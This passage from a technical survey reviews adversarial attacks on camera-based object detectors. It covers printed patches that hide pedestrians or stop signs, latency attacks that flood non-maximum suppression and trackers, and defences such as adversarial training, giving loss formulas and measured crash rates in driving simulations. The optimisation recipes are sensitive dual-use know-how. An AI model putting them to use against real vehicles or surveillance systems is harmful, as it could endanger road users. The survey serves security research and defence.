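where p is the patch and the mask m is 1 where the patch sits and 0 everywhere else. Inside the mask the patch may have any colour, so anyone can see it, and its area takes over the role of the budget ε. The difficulty is that the attacker no longer controls the pixel values that the detector receives. The printer shifts the colours, and the patch looks different with every change in distance, angle and light.

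### Optimising over random views

The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), a technique from attacks on image classifiers. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, adapted it to Faster R-CNN. In slightly simplified notation, they solve

minimise E[ L( M_t(x, p), y′ ) ] + c · ‖p − p₀‖² over all p

The expectation E is over background photos x and random transformations t, such as shifts, rotations and resizing. M_t transforms the altered sign p and pastes it onto the background, and y′ is the class the attacker wants the detector to report. The last term keeps p close to the normal sign p₀. A smaller c gives a stronger but more conspicuous attack. In practice, the attacker replaces the expectation with an average over sampled views and uses the gradient of that average to update the pixels of p.

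EOT optimises a patch only for the distortions the attacker samples. Chen and colleagues did not simulate steep viewing angles, and at 60 degrees the detector recognised their three strongest adversarial signs as stop signs.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, combined random views with two terms that make a patch easier to print and film:

L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

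L_nps = Σ min_c | p(i,j) − c |

L_tv = Σ √[ (p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))² ]

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. L_nps, the non-printability score, measures how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest printable colour. L_tv, the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. For example, a pixel with a value of 0.50 adds 0.05 to L_nps if the nearest printable value is 0.45. It adds 0.5 to L_tv if it differs from one neighbour by 0.3 and from the other by 0.4. L_tv matters because a camera blurs fine detail, so an attack that depends on pixel-sized noise would fail from a few metres away.

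### The first patches and what they measured

Chen and colleagues printed stop signs with only the red area altered and photographed them indoors from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away. One sign was designed to be detected as a person, and Faster R-CNN detected it as one in 87 percent of the photos. For a version with a fainter pattern, the rate was 13 percent.

They then filmed the strong signs from a slowly moving car, next to a real stop sign that the detector found in every frame. In 405 frames, the detector labeled the "person" sign as a person 190 times and as a stop sign once, and missed it 214 times. The attack was designed to make the detector mislabel the sign, but it hid the sign in more than half of the frames. The signs were much less effective against other detectors. Six of the seven tested found a stop sign in all 15 indoor photos of the untargeted version.

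Two months later, *DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a patch that doesn't have to touch the objects it hides. It is a 40-by-40-pixel square, placed by default in the top left corner of the image. In the targeted form, the attacker trains the patch with the patch itself as the only correct detection. The detector is not retrained, but it detects the patch and ignores everything else. On PASCAL VOC, this lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN from 75.10 to 0.98 percent, and the untargeted form lowered it to 2.90 percent.

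Liu and colleagues report that the untargeted patch lowers YOLO's score from 65.7 to 0, but the scores they list for the 20 classes average 3.4. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) identifies a more basic problem, which is that Liu and colleagues tested DPatch only digitally and never limited its colours to the range that an image can hold. No printer could reproduce such a patch, so these results are weak evidence about physical attacks.

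Thys and colleagues moved from signs to people, whose appearance varies more. They pasted the patch over the middle of each person in photos from INRIA, a pedestrian dataset, and randomly varied the patch's angle, size, brightness and contrast. The table shows YOLOv2's recall, measured against its detections on the clean images.

| Patch | Recall (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.14 |
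| Trained to lower the class score | 77.58 |
| Trained to lower class score × objectness | 39.31 |
| Trained to lower objectness | 26.46 |

The noise patch serves as a control, showing how much of the loss comes from covering part of the person. Lowering the class score worked poorly, partly because the detector tended to switch to another class. One patch trained on the product of the two scores came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

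Thys and colleagues also printed the best patch, about 40 centimetres wide, and filmed people holding it. They report that it generally worked well if held in the right position, but give no success rate. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

### Pasted patches, filmed prints and simulated scenes

A test that digitally pastes patches into images can cover thousands of them, but it usually applies the same artificial distortions as the training did. It can therefore show that the optimisation worked, but not that the pattern still works after being printed and filmed. Filming a printed patch tests this directly, though only for a few objects, rooms and cameras.

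Na and colleagues did both, using YOLOv5 and a mock shop shelf under a webcam. They filmed each combination for 150 frames, with five objects from each of two product sets. The table gives success rates in percent, with ranges where their two ways of starting the optimisation gave different results.

| Error | Snacks, pasted | Snacks, filmed | Fruit, pasted | Fruit, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
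| Hiding | 91 | 69.1 | 91–95 | 77.6 |
| Creating | 33–35 | 24.0 | 45–48 | 44.6 |
| Mislabelling | 18 | 10.1 | 21–23 | 10.2 |

The filmed tests covered only some of the classes, so the comparison is rough, but attacks seem to work less well in nearly every case once the patch is printed and filmed. Mislabelling is the hardest attack because the patch must lower the true class's score, raise another class's score from almost zero and still preserve the box. Many of the failed mislabelling attempts hid the object instead.

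TriPatch, from April 2026, is a recent attempt to hide pedestrians from many detectors. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, minimise a weighted sum of four terms. One lowers the confidence of "person" boxes, one lowers their overlap with the real person, and one keeps the patch smooth and moderately bright. The fourth concerns NMS:

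L_nms = average of φ( IoU(Bᵢ, Bⱼ) − τ ) · cᵢ · cⱼ, with φ(u) = log(1 + eᵘ)

The average runs over pairs of the highest-scoring boxes, c is a box's confidence and τ is the NMS limit. Yan and colleagues want the boxes to suppress each other. However, φ grows with overlap, so minimising this term pushes boxes apart, and NMS then removes fewer of them. NMS couldn't hide a person in any case, because it always keeps the best box in a cluster. If the term helps, as their ablation test suggests, it is probably because minimising it also lowers confidence.

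They describe seven detectors but give results for eight. The table shows each detector's mAP against a patch trained on that detector, with the clean detections counted as 100 percent. The second column shows results for the patch by Thys and colleagues in the same comparison.

| Detector | Thys and colleagues, INRIA | TriPatch, INRIA | TriPatch, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.66 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
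| YOLOv3 | 13.89 | 11.98 | 1.33 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.74 | 2.15 | 0.40 |
| YOLOv4 | 19.67 | 18.87 | 11.25 |
| YOLOv5 | 13.39 | 6.19 | 3.55 |
| YOLOv8 | 16.24 | 7.42 | 2.78 |
| YOLOv9 | 15.78 | 6.95 | 2.52 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.41 | 28.40 | 8.31 |

TriPatch beats the 2019 patch on every detector, but only narrowly on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4. Yan and colleagues write that attacks are generally more effective on INRIA, yet all eight of these scores are lower on COCO.

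Every patch Yan and colleagues tested reduced every detector to 45 percent or less, even when they had trained the patch on a different model. How well patches transfer between particular models is less clear, because the paper's axis labels swap the training and target models relative to its explanation. Patches trained on YOLO models probably left Faster R-CNN at 32 to 44 percent on INRIA. Under the other reading, a patch trained on YOLOv2 would have reduced Faster R-CNN to about 1 percent, far below the 28.40 percent achieved by the patch trained on Faster R-CNN itself.

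For the physical test, volunteers wore a 24-centimetre print at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera and at angles of up to 30 degrees, with 20 trials for each combination. Yan and colleagues report high success rates, but many surveillance cameras film people from much further away.

A simulator can vary distance, angle and weather systematically. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) collects 23 physical attacks and 48 detectors and uses the driving simulator CARLA to show every attack under identical conditions. Its main test renders 7,200 images per attack, covering ten kinds of weather, eight directions and five distances.

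Attacks on vehicles lowered the detectors' average recall by up to 50 percent, and attacks on people by less than 20 percent. Lian and colleagues suggest that the vehicle attacks worked better because their designers optimised them in three dimensions, whereas most attacks on people are flat patches. They also found weaker effects than the original papers reported, which they attribute to newer detectors and more varied views.

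The benchmark imports finished patterns, so it tests most detectors against attacks made for other models. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a detector would withstand a patch trained against it. The simulator also leaves out real printers and cameras.

### Training detectors against patches

Adversarial training attacks a model while it is learning and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) place a patch at a random position inside about half of the object boxes, divide it into 64 squares and keep the 32 with the largest gradients. They also add faint noise of at most 4/255 to the whole image.

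They then attacked the trained Faster R-CNN with full access to its weights. Against the patch attack of Thys and colleagues, the defence raised AP50 on INRIA from 37.3 percent to 77.6, while lowering the score on clean images only from 96.2 to 95.4. Against AdvTexture, which covers a person's clothing with a repeating pattern, it raised AP50 from 0.2 to 60.2.

Training on square patches alone gave 35.4 percent against the Thys patch, no better than ordinary training. Adding the faint noise raised this to 72.8 percent. Li and colleagues think the noise keeps the model from adapting too narrowly to patches.

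PBCAT helps some detectors more than others. Under the same patch attack, it raised the score of DN-DETR, a transformer, from 2.4 to 56.3, but that of FCOS, a one-stage detector, only from 53.9 to 58.0. Li and colleagues did not test YOLO. They tested physical attacks only on four existing videos of people in adversarial clothing, and the trained detector found the people in most frames. Nobody had designed that clothing to beat PBCAT, so the videos are an easier test than the digital attacks.

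### From a fooled detector to a fooled car

Many researchers doubt that these results matter for complete systems, because a car doesn't act on a single frame and its tracker can bridge a few missed detections. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) found in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* that an attack on the detector alone must succeed in more than 98 percent of cases to affect tracking. But when they designed the false detections to mislead the tracker, they succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time by attacking three frames on average, while ordinary attacks succeeded at most 25 percent of the time.

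In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed adversarial stop signs at distances from 45 down to 4 metres and fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, planner and brakes. At 25 to 35 miles per hour, none of the existing attacks made the car run a stop sign, although the best one hid the sign from its target detector 71 percent of the time. The attacks worked mostly at long range. Under one attack on YOLOv3, the detector still found the sign in 90.4 percent of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before the car had to brake.

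Wang and colleagues traced this partly to the random views used in EOT. Earlier attacks sampled all sign sizes equally. But when a car drives at constant speed, a sign's size s in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance, so the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². They sampled sizes in that proportion and left out distances at which the car could no longer stop. The redesigned signs raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average, and to 100 percent for YOLOv5 at 35 miles per hour.

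Tracking protected pedestrians less. In the same simulation, an existing adversarial T-shirt led to collisions in 47 percent of runs, and the redesigned version in 82 percent.

The same group then tested three published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models, without access to the cars' software (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). Of 30 combinations of attack, training model, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in every run, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car.

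Three of the four cars stored signs by location. After detecting a sign for one second, they still reacted to it a minute after the researchers had hidden it. This makes hiding a real sign much harder than creating a phantom one. If a car has ten independent chances to recognise a sign, an attack that hides the sign with 90 percent probability each time succeeds on all ten only 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). An attack that creates a phantom sign with 10 percent probability each time succeeds at least once 65 percent of the time.

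Memory can't explain all of the failed attacks, though. The fourth car cleared the sign from its memory within 20 seconds, yet all six attacks tried on it failed, while the two successful attacks both fooled the same car, which did have such a memory. The attacks probably also failed because they transferred poorly from the attackers' models to the cars' unknown detectors. The tests also took place at 5 miles per hour, which gave the cars far more time to recognise each sign than they would have in traffic.

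## Attacks that make detection slow

Latency attacks slow a detector down. The attacker looks for a step whose running time depends on the content of the picture, then designs a picture that makes this step as slow as possible. A car at 35 miles per hour travels almost 16 metres in a second, so if its detector finds a stop sign one second late, the car may already be too close to stop in time.

### Sponge examples and why they fail on detectors

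In 2021, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs that make a neural network use more energy and time. Each layer of a network passes on numbers called activations, and in many networks a large share of these are zero. Some specialised chips save work by skipping multiplications by zero. A sponge example makes as many activations as possible non-zero, so these chips can skip fewer multiplications.

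Before developing Phantom Sponges, Shapira and colleagues tried a sponge attack on YOLO, but it did not slow the detector. On most images, the vast majority of YOLO's activations are already non-zero, so the attack could make very few more of them non-zero. This is probably because YOLOv5 uses the activation function SiLU, x/(1 + e^(−x)), which is exactly zero only when x is zero. SiLU turns −1 into −0.27, for example, whereas ReLU, the classic choice, turns every negative number into zero.

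The standard routines on ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) generally do not skip scattered zeros, according to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The network's own computation is therefore a poor target, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) is a better one because its work depends on how many boxes pass the confidence threshold.

### What NMS costs

Suppose that n boxes reach NMS and that no two of them overlap enough for a removal. In the first round, the program compares the highest-scoring box with the n − 1 others. In the next round, it compares the second box with the remaining n − 2, and so on. The total is

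(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2

The maximum number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of boxes. The 80 boxes of an ordinary driving image need at most 3,160 comparisons. Shapira and colleagues' strongest attack produces 19,200 boxes (240 times as many), which need up to 184 million comparisons (about 58,000 times as many).

In the worst case, each round of NMS leaves one box fewer than the round before, and the rounds run one after another, so their comparisons add up. Shapira and colleagues correctly observe that the boxes decrease by one each round, but they mistakenly give the worst case as n!, which multiplies the numbers from 1 to n. For five boxes, the sum is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 comparisons, while 5! is 120. For 80 boxes, the factorial has 119 digits, more comparisons than any computer could finish. Shapira and colleagues measured NMS at 2.2 milliseconds (ms)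 for 80 boxes and 37.1 ms for 19,200.

In principle, NMS is much cheaper when many boxes overlap, because a removed box drops out of all later rounds. If all n boxes were identical, the first round would remove everything after n − 1 comparisons. On a GPU, most of this saving disappears. In their paper on the attack Overload, Chen and colleagues divide the usual GPU version into four steps:

1. Discard the boxes with low scores, in time proportional to n.
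2. Sort the rest by score, in time proportional to n log n.
3. Calculate the IoU of every pair, in time proportional to n².
4. Go down the list and delete the duplicates, in time proportional to at most n².

The program calculates all the overlaps in step 3 before it knows which boxes will survive. Chen and colleagues timed NMS on artificial boxes, once with identical boxes and once with a setting under which no box could be removed. The time grew quadratically in both cases, and the second case took about twice as long whatever the number of boxes. They summarise this as

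T = s · (n² + b·n)

where b is the number of boxes that survive and s depends on the hardware. If few boxes survive, T is close to s·n², and if all survive, it is 2s·n². An attacker can thus at most double the time by making boxes survive, but can multiply it by up to 20 by sending more boxes into NMS.

The square law only applies to large numbers of boxes. For small n, fixed overheads take up nearly all the time, so Chen and colleagues also give a simpler model with a flat region:

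T ≈ T_base if n ≤ N, and T ≈ α·n² if n > N

T_base and N depend on the GPU. Because of the flat region, an image of a street with a few hundred candidates takes no longer to process than one of an empty street, and an attack that adds only a few hundred boxes does not slow detection. Chen and colleagues ran their main tests on a Jetson NX, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras. On one attacked image, the detector passed 4,098 boxes to NMS and took 18.7 ms in total, slightly more than the 16.9 ms it took on the slowest clean image.

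The model gives only a rough prediction for a single image. In the same test, one image with 24,248 boxes took 179.6 ms and another with 24,859 took 293.8 ms, although fewer boxes survived in the slower one. Gu and colleagues note in their survey that running time also depends on preset limits, whether the program handles each class separately, and how well it uses the processor.

### Phantom Sponges and the attempt to keep the real objects

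A flood of phantom boxes is easy to notice if the real objects disappear at the same time. Shapira and colleagues therefore designed their universal perturbation to delay the detector while preserving its original detections. They minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

L = λ₁ · L_count + λ₂ · L_area + λ₃ · L_keep

**L_count** adds up T_conf − (objectness × "car" score) over all candidates whose product is below the confidence threshold T_conf, and divides by the total number of candidates. With a threshold of 0.25, a candidate with a product of 0.10 adds 0.15 to the sum. A candidate above the threshold adds nothing, so L_count does not push its score any higher.

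**L_area** is the average area of the boxes that reach NMS. As with Daedalus, shrinking the boxes lets more of them survive NMS and leaves room for other boxes.

**L_keep** pairs each object that the detector found on the clean image with the final box that overlaps it best on the attacked image, then averages 1 − IoU over the pairs. It uses the detector's own output, so the attacker needs no annotated images.

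The attack targets a single class because some versions of NMS process each class separately. If 19,200 boxes were spread evenly over 80 classes, each class would have 240 boxes, and NMS would need at most 2.3 million comparisons, compared with 184 million if all the boxes were in one class. The newer version of NMS, which processes all classes together, took about the same time with or without a target class. Up close, the finished perturbation looks like thousands of tiny cars.

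Shapira and colleagues set λ₃ to 1 − λ₁, so increasing the weight on keeping objects reduces the weight on creating phantoms. The table shows results for the small YOLOv5 model (YOLOv5s) on street scenes from Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD), a large driving dataset.

| Perturbation | Boxes reaching NMS | NMS time (ms) | Original objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2.2 | 100% |
| Smaller budget, λ₃ = 0.4 | 9,000 | 13 | 77% |
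| Larger budget, λ₃ = 0.2 | 16,000 | 25.8 | 45.3% |
| Larger budget, λ₃ = 0 | 19,200 | 37.1 | 18% |

The paper's main result is that, with the smaller budget, the attack increased processing time by 45 percent while keeping 77 percent of the objects. NMS took about six times as long, but total time rose much less because the network's own time did not change.

When Shapira and colleagues added their strongest perturbation to 15 driving clips, the average time per frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 ms, and the frame rate fell from about 40 to 16 per second. The whole increase came from NMS, which went from 3 to 40.5 ms while everything else stayed at 21.7 ms. The paper reports a 251 percent increase in processing time, but the attacked clips took about 2.5 times as long, which is an increase of 152 percent. This perturbation had no term for keeping objects, and it preserved only 18 percent of them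 on the BDD images. The figure of 77 percent of objects kept was therefore measured with a different perturbation from the one that lowered the frame rate to 16 per second.

When the attack must leave real objects detectable, it places most of its phantom boxes near the sides of the image rather than in the centre, where road users usually appear. This depends on the camera always recording similar scenes. On the varied photos of PASCAL VOC, the settings that had produced 9,000 boxes on driving images produced only 3,000, and NMS took just 5.4 ms.

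### Overload and the case for confidence alone

Since surviving boxes can at most double the NMS time, Chen and colleagues dropped the terms for area and overlap. Overload raises only the confidence of the candidates:

maximise Σᵢ F(confidence of candidate i)

F can be any increasing function, but the choice strongly affects the delay. With F(c) = log c, the attacked images took a median of 167.4 ms on the Jetson and sent a median of 22,273 boxes to NMS. With F(c) = −log(1 − c), the medians were 26.6 ms and 10,955 boxes. The slope of log c is steepest at low scores, so the attack mainly raises the scores of candidates still below the confidence threshold, whereas −log(1 − c) is steepest near 1, so the attack mainly raises boxes that have already passed it. TOG's object-creating attack also raises −log(1 − c), which suggests that an attack designed to create false objects is a poor way to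 delay a detector.

Overload also uses spatial attention, which divides the image into a grid and counts the boxes in each cell. It then reduces the step size in cells that are already full or where further changes no longer produce boxes. This had the largest effect on the smallest model, YOLOv5n, where the median time rose from 59.3 ms with plain PGD to 128.9 ms with spatial attention. On YOLOv5s, it rose from 209.6 to 217.8 ms.

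The attack takes less computation without the overlap term. Chen and colleagues tried to add a term for the overlap of all pairs, but its gradients did not fit in their GPU's 32 gigabytes of memory. Adding the area term increased the time for 16 images from 180 to 240 seconds without making the attack more effective.

On the Jetson, the median time for YOLOv5s rose from 16.4 ms on clean images to 217.8 ms under attack. Chen and colleagues then ran 1,000 images through a simulated pipeline on four GPUs. The table shows the average time per image for YOLOv5s.

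| GPU | Clean (ms) | Attacked (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson NX | 23 | 230 | 10.0 |
| GTX 1080 Ti | 11 | 62 | 5.6 |
| A10 | 14 | 52 | 3.7 |
| A100 | 16 | 54 | 3.4 |

An attacked image took more than three times as long even on the A100, a data-centre GPU. A camera recording at 30 frames per second delivers a frame every 33 ms, so all four GPUs would fall behind.

An adversarial image also delays the clean images queued behind it. When a quarter of the images in the pipeline were adversarial, the Jetson's rate fell from 43.5 to 12.3 images per second. When all of them were, it fell to 4.3.

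Overload takes minutes to compute a separate perturbation for each image, so an attacker could not use it in this form on live video. Like Phantom Sponges, it did not transfer to models that the attacker had not trained on, not even between different sizes of YOLOv5.

### How much delay an attacker gives up to keep the objects

Groundswell, an attack from 2026, keeps objects detectable by leaving part of the image unchanged. In *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi found that more than 71 percent of objects in BDD images appear in a horizontal band covering the middle 30 percent of the picture. Groundswell adds its universal perturbation only above and below such a band.

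The attacker chooses a target share of objects to protect. In each round of training, the program calculates the share of clean detections inside the band. If the share is above the target, the program narrows the band, and otherwise it widens it. For a target of 0.8, the band settled at about 40 percent of the image. The loss contains only a count term and an area term, similar to those in Phantom Sponges.

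The table shows results on an RTX 3090, a fast desktop GPU.

| Detector | Target share | Boxes reaching NMS | Total time (ms) | Original objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | clean image | 101 | 15.2 | 100% |
| YOLOv5s | 0 | 19,000 | 41.4 | 18.1% |
| YOLOv5s | 0.4 | 17,300 | 38.4 | 38.2% |
| YOLOv5s | 0.8 | 13,000 | 24.0 | 64.3% |
| YOLOv8s | clean image | 52 | 12.8 | 100% |
| YOLOv8s | 0 | 6,400 | 18.2 | 21.2% |
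| YOLOv8s | 0.8 | 4,400 | 14.2 | 69.6% |
| YOLOv11s | clean image | 50 | 15.3 | 100% |
| YOLOv11s | 0 | 7,500 | 20.9 | 8.7% |
| YOLOv11s | 0.8 | 6,200 | 18.7 | 50.1% |

On YOLOv5s, raising the share of kept objects from 18 to 64 percent reduces the added delay by about two thirds. The detector kept fewer objects than expected from the target of 0.8, probably because it also uses information from the altered areas around the band.

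The newer YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 slow down much less than YOLOv5 because they produce a third as many candidates at this image size (8,400 instead of 25,200). NMS therefore needs at most about a ninth as many comparisons.

Xia and colleagues state that highly automated cars need an answer within 30 ms and conclude that Groundswell can push detectors past such limits. In their results, the total time exceeds 30 ms only on YOLOv5s, and only with settings that make the detector lose more than half of its objects. On an RTX 3080, a target of 0.5 led to 42.6 ms with 43 percent of the objects kept, while a target of 0.8 led to 29.3 ms with 64 percent. A slower computer would probably exceed the limit more easily.

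Phantom Sponges offers nearly the same trade-off as Groundswell in these tests, with a time of 24.9 ms and 62.9 percent of the objects kept on YOLOv5s. The gap of about one millisecond between the two attacks means little, because the time outside NMS, which should be constant, varies between 10.7 and 14.6 ms across their YOLOv5s results. Groundswell has a clearer advantage in training time. It takes about 50 seconds per pass over the training images, compared with 250 for Phantom Sponges, because it does not have to compare boxes with the original detections.

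### Attacks through a query interface or a projector

Phantom Sponges, Overload and Groundswell all need the model's gradients. A detector that runs as an online service returns only its final boxes, so an attacker can't see whether a change to the image has raised a hidden candidate's score from 0.05 to 0.20. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Steal Now and Attack Later*, avoid this problem by starting with real objects. They collect small pieces of public photos in which a detector finds something and paste them into a grid over the target image. They then weaken the pasted pixels step by step until the change fits an L-infinity budget, querying the victim's model as they go and replacing pieces in which it no longer detects anything.

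With up to 4,000 queries per image and a large perturbation budget of 32 out of 255, the attack succeeded on 81 percent of the images against YOLOv8, 29 percent against DETR and 15 percent against Google's commercial vision service. It never succeeded against Microsoft's Azure service, which discards objects that cover less than 5 percent of the image. With a perturbation budget of 8, the attack succeeded on at most 9 percent of the images against any model.

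These figures are weak evidence about delay because Chen and colleagues did not measure time. They count an attack as successful if the model reports more than 20 additional objects. Even if each object came from ten candidates, the increase would be a few hundred boxes, which the Overload experiments suggest is too few to slow NMS noticeably. The attack does show that someone without access to a model can add phantom boxes to its output.

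*Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception* (Muller, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents DetStorm, a latency attack that uses a projector to work in the physical world. The attacker first computes a universal pattern for each of 119 kinds of surface, such as walls, roads and parked cars. During the attack, a camera films the scene, a segmentation network identifies the surfaces, and a program assembles the matching patterns into one picture for the projector. A laptop can update this picture about 29 times per second, so the projection follows changes in the scene.

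They projected patterns in 34 outdoor tests while a research car recorded the scene, and later replayed the recordings on five GPUs. The complete pipeline, with YOLOv5s and a tracker, had the following processing times per frame, in seconds:

| GPU | Without attack | Average under attack | Longest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 0.13 | 7.17 | 8.1 |
| Jetson TX2 | 0.11 | 3.2 | 6.05 |
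| RTX 2080 Ti | 0.062 | 1.79 | 3 |
| RTX 3070 | 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.6 |
| RTX 3080 | 0.013 | 0.175 | 0.56 |

The comparison with times without an attack is approximate, because those times come from BDD images rather than from the same streets. In the digital version of the test, processing on the RTX 2080 Ti took more than 50 times as long, although the average number of final objects rose only about sixfold. The number of candidates that reached NMS might explain the difference, but Muller and colleagues do not report it.

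In a driving simulator, an attack slowed object detection in Autoware, an open-source driving system, as the car approached a stalled vehicle. Whenever the delay was 0.27 seconds or more, the car braked dangerously hard in clear weather, because its laser scanner detected the obstacle only at the last moment, and crashed in rain, because the scanner missed it. The average delays on the two newest desktop GPUs tested were below 0.27 seconds, but the longest were above it.

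The attack is easy to notice, since its brightest parts were on average 81 percent brighter than the surface around them. Muller and colleagues estimate that the attacker must light up at least half of the visible scene to cause a significant delay, which is easier on a narrow street than on an open road. Patterns computed for one detector did not slow any other, not even another size of YOLOv5.

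### Why tracking slows down as well

Averaged over the DetStorm experiments, the tracker took 42 percent of the processing time under attack, NMS took 41 percent and the network took 17 percent. A typical tracker repeats three steps for every frame:

1. It predicts where each existing track, or followed object, should now be.
2. It compares the predictions with the new detections and matches them. With T tracks and D detections, this means up to T × D comparisons. The usual matching method, the Hungarian algorithm, can then take time proportional to the cube of the larger number.
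3. It updates the matched tracks, starts new ones for unmatched detections, and deletes tracks that have had no match for a set number of frames.

Trackers wait before deleting a track that has no matching detection, so that a pedestrian who walks behind a van can keep the same track. This wait also lets phantom tracks accumulate. Suppose a scene contains 10 cars, and an attack adds 40 phantom detections at new positions in every frame. If the tracker starts a track for each phantom and keeps it for 30 frames, it soon holds 1,200 phantom tracks. The number of box-track pairs to compare rises from 10 × 10 = 100 to 50 × 1,210 = 60,500, although the detector reports only five times as many boxes.

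Real trackers are more careful. Many delete a new track unless the detector finds the object in several consecutive frames, so phantoms that jump around in every frame would never become lasting tracks. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SlowTrack*, designed a schedule that meets this condition. Let H be the number of consecutive frames that a tracker needs to confirm a track, and R the number of frames for which it keeps a lost one. The attack divides the image into regions and proceeds as follows:

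1. It creates phantoms in one region for H frames, until the tracker confirms them.
2. It moves on to the next region. The phantoms in the first region disappear, but their tracks remain in memory.
3. Before R frames have passed, it briefly shows the phantoms in the first region again, which restarts the waiting period.

With this schedule, the attack can maintain up to R − H + 1 regions full of phantom tracks while showing phantoms in only one region at a time. The attack's loss has a score term and an area term, like the loss in Phantom Sponges. It also has a matching term that makes returning phantoms similar enough to their old tracks for the tracker to match them to those tracks.

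Ma and colleagues chose to target the tracker because detectors usually limit the number of boxes they output. If the limit is D_max, the tracker's comparisons can still grow to about R × D_max². With a limit of 300 boxes and R = 30 frames, that would be 2.7 million comparisons per frame. They also argue that the limit bounds NMS time, but this is true only if the program applies it before NMS. The Ultralytics code applies its limit of 300 to the boxes that leave NMS, so it limits the tracker's work but not NMS time. Muller and colleagues give 30,000 as the usual limit on boxes entering NMS, which is more than YOLOv5 can produce at its normal image size.

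SlowTrack caused about 2.9 times as much latency as earlier attacks aimed only at the detector, averaged over four perception pipelines. Ma and colleagues also tested it in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's driving system. The paper's abstract gives a crash rate of about 95 percent over two traffic scenarios, but its introduction gives about 70 percent, so the actual rate is uncertain. Both passages give a rate of about 30 percent for earlier attacks. SlowTrack alters every frame digitally and needs full access to the detector, but not to the tracker.

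The choice of tracker also affects the delay. Muller and colleagues fed the same kind of phantoms to several trackers and found much larger delays in two that use a neural network to compare objects' appearance. StrongSORT++ had about nine times the relative slowdown of SORT, the simple tracker in their main tests.

### When the detector no longer uses NMS

NMS-free detectors such as YOLO26 lack the step that Phantom Sponges and Overload exploit, so they do the same amount of work for every image. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could still delay the complete system by flooding the tracker. They attacked YOLO26, its predecessor YOLOv10, and RT-DETR, a fast relative of DETR.

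TrackFlood maximises a count of detections plus a reward for spreading them out:

L_flood + 0.1 · L_spread, with L_flood = Σᵢ σ( 50 · (cᵢ − 0.25) )

Here cᵢ is the confidence of candidate i, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The actual number of boxes above the 0.25 threshold changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the formula replaces it with a smooth count. A candidate with a confidence of 0.05 adds almost nothing, one with 0.24 adds 0.38, one with 0.26 adds 0.62, and one with 0.90 adds 1. L_spread is the variance of the box positions. It is larger when the phantoms lie far apart, which makes the tracker more likely to treat them as separate objects. Gu and colleagues did not test how much the spread term contributes.

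RT-DETR resisted this loss because it has only 300 candidates and is trained to avoid reporting the same object twice. The attack on this model instead pushes every candidate's confidence towards 0.55.

Gu and colleagues trained one universal perturbation for each detector and measured its effect on 593 new frames from KITTI, a collection of driving videos. They ran everything on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful computer from the same family as the Jetson NX. They measured on the target device partly because a re-test called EVADE had found that several published attacks on NMS lose most of their effect on other hardware. The table shows each value without and with the attack, using the ByteTrack tracker.

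| Detector | Detections per frame | Active tracks | Tracker time (ms) | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 6.0 → 9.1 | 2.5 → 6.1 | 2.35 → 2.93 | × 1.11 |
| YOLOv10 | 5.9 → 14.2 | 2.3 → 9.1 | 2.26 → 3.60 | × 1.24 |
| RT-DETR | 22.8 → 65.4 | 7.8 → 28.8 | 3.06 → 6.80 | × 1.22 |

In all the tests, the detectors' own running time changed by no more than 1 percent. The tracker slowed down, but its time grew less than the number of comparisons did. For RT-DETR, the number of detections multiplied by the number of active tracks rose about tenfold, while the tracker's time doubled. As with NMS, fixed overhead seems to take most of the time when there are few boxes. The total slowdown was modest with these nearly invisible perturbations, and severe delays appeared only with much larger ones.

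A slow step that does not depend on the number of boxes can make an attack's relative slowdown look smaller. The tracker BOT-SORT first estimates how the camera has moved, which took about 12 to 21 ms per frame. The attack made the tracker 1.23 times slower with this step switched on, and 3.08 times slower with it switched off and the same detections. The attack added a similar amount of time in both cases, but that time was a much larger share of the total when the step was off.

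The effect also depends on whether the detector and tracker take turns or run at the same time. Gu and colleagues ran them one after the other, so every millisecond added to the tracker delayed the result. Many systems instead start detecting objects in the next frame while the tracker is still working on the current one. There, a slower tracker reduces the frame rate only once it takes longer than the detector, and beyond that point the tracker's running time alone determines the frame rate.

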